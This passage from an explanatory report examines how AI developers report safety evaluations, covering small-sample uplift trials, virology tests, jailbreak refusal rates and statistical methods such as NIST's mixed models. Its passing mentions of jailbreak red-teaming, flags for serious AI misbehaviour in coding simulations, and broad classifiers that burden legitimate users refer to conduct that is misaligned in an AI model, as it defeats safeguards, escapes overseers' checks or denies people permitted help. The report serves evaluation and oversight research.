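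Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, but different reports met different criteria. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it but left out the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores but left out labelled confidence intervals. None of the three published an example question, a full account of how they tried to get the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed their conclusions.

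Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's developers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores may have meant only that the easier format could no longer separate the two models. Another example is a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4. Even if readers knew exactly what it tested, a model that got half of the questions right would have a 95% interval of 34–66%.

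STREAM's first version leaves out the studies with the fewest participants: red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

### System cards from 2026

Anthropic reported several such studies in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which it also released with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

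| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry uplift trial | 7 PhD chemists with the model, 3 with only the internet | Moderate uplift for most participants |
| Biology uplift trial | 5 teams of three people, all with the model | Every team's plan had critical gaps |
| Plant disease exercise | 6 biologists, each paired with an expert in language models | 2 of 3 generalist teams beat all 3 specialist teams |
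| RNA design task | 57 people; 8 attempts by the model | Model's average exceeded the people's 75th percentile |

The card's text gives no confidence intervals for the three team and uplift studies, but readers can estimate from the sample sizes what the studies could show. In the chemistry trial, with groups of seven and three, a t-test has 80% power only if the true averages differ by about 2.2 standard deviations. Anthropic writes that the model gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but reports no test, so "significant" is best read as "large" rather than "statistically significant". In the biology trial, all five plans had critical gaps, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that could produce a plan without them is 45%.

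Anthropic calls the plant disease exercise its strongest piece of evidence that the model can replace rare expertise. But the three generalist teams can be assigned to six places in a ranking in 20 ways, and in four of them generalists take the top two places. A result like this would happen one time in five if the teams' background made no difference. Anthropic also suggests that the model "nullified" the specialists' advantage, which is a claim of equivalence based on three teams per group. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure the specialists' advantage without it.

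The RNA task has a much better human baseline, with 57 participants. Their 75th percentile could lie anywhere between about the 64th and 86th percentile of the wider group of specialists, which is precise enough for a rough comparison. Anthropic plots the model's individual attempts, except any that scored below the human median. The plot gives some idea of how much the model varies on this task, but not of how well it would do on other design problems.

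Anthropic used these studies to inform two decisions. It treated the model as able to give significant help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and applied matching safeguards. It also concluded that the model could not replace the experts needed to develop novel ones, though it called this "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It based the second decision mainly on weaknesses that reviewers described, such as a lack of original ideas and a tendency to carry out plans despite noticing their flaws. That is sensible when the counts are so small, but reporting intervals would still have helped readers see how little they could conclude from the counts.

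Other parts of the card report results well. Anthropic states a numerical threshold for each automated test and reports results above and below it, such as scores of 0.77 and 0.91 on two virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80. It corrected an older model's scores after finding errors in the test software. When it introduced new measures for the RNA task, it kept applying the thresholds to the old ones, so it could not gain by switching to the measure with the more convenient result.

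A developer can also base its argument on a comparison with an earlier model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the new model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such a comparison can save expert time, but it is a non-inferiority claim and needs a stated margin. Any uncertainty about the earlier model also carries over to the new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the share of fixed jailbreak prompts that each model refused. OpenAI wrote half of these prompts with an attacking model it had not used to generate training data, which makes the test a better guide to new attacks. For adaptive attackers, the card reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, which shows the effect of retrying. It also states that its hardest test sets do not represent ordinary traffic. According to the change log, OpenAI corrected medical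 scores after a configuration error and added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The same card has weaker passages. OpenAI describes a worse score on hateful image requests as "not statistically significant" but does not give the number of requests in the text, so readers can't tell whether the test could have detected a real decline. In the overview, OpenAI writes that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. The precision of that ratio depends mostly on the number of flags, which the overview omits. If the older model had 20 flags and Astra had 10, a difference this large would happen by chance about 10% of the time, whereas chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the counts were 200 and 100.

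### A claim matched to its data

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) show how researchers can limit their claims to what a small set of expert labels supports. They built a fast filter that scores how urgent a cancer patient's query is, so that a hospital chatbot can pass dangerous cases to a clinician. Two oncologists graded 200 queries, but the main results use only the 90 that came from real patients. The other 110 were synthetic, and the comparison language models performed much better on them.

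Řeháček and colleagues measured the filter's agreement with the oncologists on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors count more. For medical urgency, the filter scored 0.65, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 for two open-weight language models. For psychological urgency, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.76 and 0.89. None of these differences was significant. The researchers "claim competitiveness, not equivalence", because an equivalence test would succeed only with a margin of 0.18. Many papers would have concluded from the same results that the filter was as good as the language models.

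A margin that wide would be nearly useless. On medical urgency, the filter scored only 0.13 below the agreement between the two oncologists. On psychological urgency, it scored 0.17 below a frontier model, a difference the researchers regard as clear.

The researchers also report problems that make their results look weaker. They tried 13 versions of the filter for each kind of urgency and chose the best one using the same 90 queries, so they warn that its scores are probably too high. On a third scale, the sensitivity of the topic, the oncologists disagreed on 101 of the 200 queries. Almost all the disagreements concerned one boundary, which the researchers later settled with a rule. Because the labels then depended on that rule, they declined to rank the systems on this scale.

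Their statement that the filter "misses no emergencies" is less careful. It missed none of the nine emergencies labelled by the oncologists, which gives an upper bound of 28% on its miss rate. It also missed none of the 28 labelled by a language model, for a bound of 10%. One of the open-weight models missed eight of those 28, and a difference this one-sided is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008). But the filter also flagged 19.5% of harmless queries, while the language model flagged none. Some of the filter's advantage therefore comes from a lower threshold for flagging queries, as the researchers acknowledge.

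### Guidance on analysis and reporting

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the report separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

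Accuracy on the fixed benchmark and generalized accuracy need different intervals, because only the second includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. With the illustrative variances used earlier for one model with a harm rate of 8%, 100 prompts with one response each give a standard error of 1.8 points for the fixed set and 2.7 for the population of prompts. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the population. Most safety claims are about new requests, so they need the wider interval.

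AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the probability p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analysis treats question difficulties as draws from a distribution, which it estimates from all the models' answers together. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question were more consistent in the set about tables.

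The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is free software for fitting similar models with Bayesian methods. It represents the levels of an evaluation, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within topics, and uses information from the other levels when estimating each one. Suppose one category has 1 harmful response out of 5, and the other categories together provide as much information as 20 prompts with a 5% harm rate. The estimate for that category would be (1 + 1)/(5 + 20), or 8%, instead of 20%. This makes estimates for small categories more stable, but it can hide a category that is much worse than the others, so a report should also include the raw counts.

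The institute found that the software handled tasks that models always or never solved. This is promising for rare harms, where most prompts never draw a harmful response. The institute's examples use real benchmarks, so they can't show whether the intervals have the right coverage. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues described earlier provide some evidence for this general approach.

NIST and the institute mainly offer methods of analysis, while checklists set out what to publish. Kaur's template for tests that find no harm has 22 fields, and the table compares it with two others.

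| Topic | Kaur's template | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Bean and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Not covered | Who graded, how, and how well they agreed | Raters' demographics and the spread of their labels |
| Prompts | Number, correlation and effective sample size | Number | Number and statistical power |
| Responses | Number per prompt | Number of runs | Uncertainty of main scores |
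| Training seeds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Calibration bins | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, partly fills the gap on seeds. Authors must state whether they report error bars and which sources of variation, such as random starting weights, the bars include. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes another NIST draft, on running automated benchmarks, that has a separate stage for analysis and reporting.

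Kaur's most distinctive field is the strongest claim the design supports. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts and the elevated harm rate is 1%, the developer may say that the odds of that rate have fallen at least tenfold. If the elevated rate is instead 0.01%, the developer may report only that the harm rate is below 0.57%.

Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Anglin's similar shortcut with the Agresti–Coull interval is simpler when there are enough harmful responses to estimate the correlation. When there are no harmful responses, the beta-binomial model described earlier is the better choice.

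### What to report

None of these checklists covers everything that the evidence in the earlier sections shows to matter. A short combined list would be:

| Topic | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Labels | Scoring rule; number and qualifications of experts; agreement before discussion; each expert's harm rate; for an LLM judge, the version, full instructions and errors against expert labels |
| Prompts | Source and number; families of related prompts; harmful responses in each family; type of interval; smallest difference the study could detect |
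| Responses | Number per prompt; temperature; harmful responses to each prompt; rule for combining them |
| Seeds | Number of training runs per recipe; each run's score; what the seed controlled |
| Bins | Number and type of bins; number of labels; the score a perfectly calibrated classifier would get; the result with different bins |

In the running example, the developer would report both counts, the interval for their difference and the fact that each recipe had only one training run.

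### Cost, secrecy and decisions that can't wait

A single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so developers can object that better statistics cost too much. But evaluators can report much of the list at almost no cost, because they already have the counts. Chandrahas offers a free program that turns a table of results into intervals and significance tests. It is less suitable for very small studies, because its interval for paired comparisons uses the bootstrap, which performed badly in Arawjo's tests with up to 100 items.

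Some items require new work. In the running example, a second expert would need 12.5 hours to label 50 of the 200 responses at 15 minutes each. Additional training runs of a frontier model may be too expensive, but evaluators can easily report that there was only one.

Companies have stronger reasons to withhold test questions than statistics. Published questions can end up in training data, and some could help an attacker. Publishing the number of prompts, the number of harmful responses and the agreement between experts is much less risky, although a detailed breakdown could show attackers where a model is weakest. When a company withholds details for security reasons, Reed and colleagues accept confirmation from an outside party who has seen them. They also suggest publishing one example question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary.

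A developer may also have to decide before the evidence is statistically significant. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators identify the decision first and agree on a threshold while they design the test, so that nobody argues about the threshold after seeing the results. The threshold does not have to be a p-value. If models A and B cost the same and are equally useful, and there is an 87% chance that B has the lower harm rate, the developer should release B.

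When a mistake could be catastrophic, the developer can act as if the danger exists until the evidence rules it out. Anthropic took this approach to known types of weapons, writing that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. The precaution burdens legitimate users. Anthropic gave its classifiers broad coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and it acknowledges that it still needs to make them more precise.
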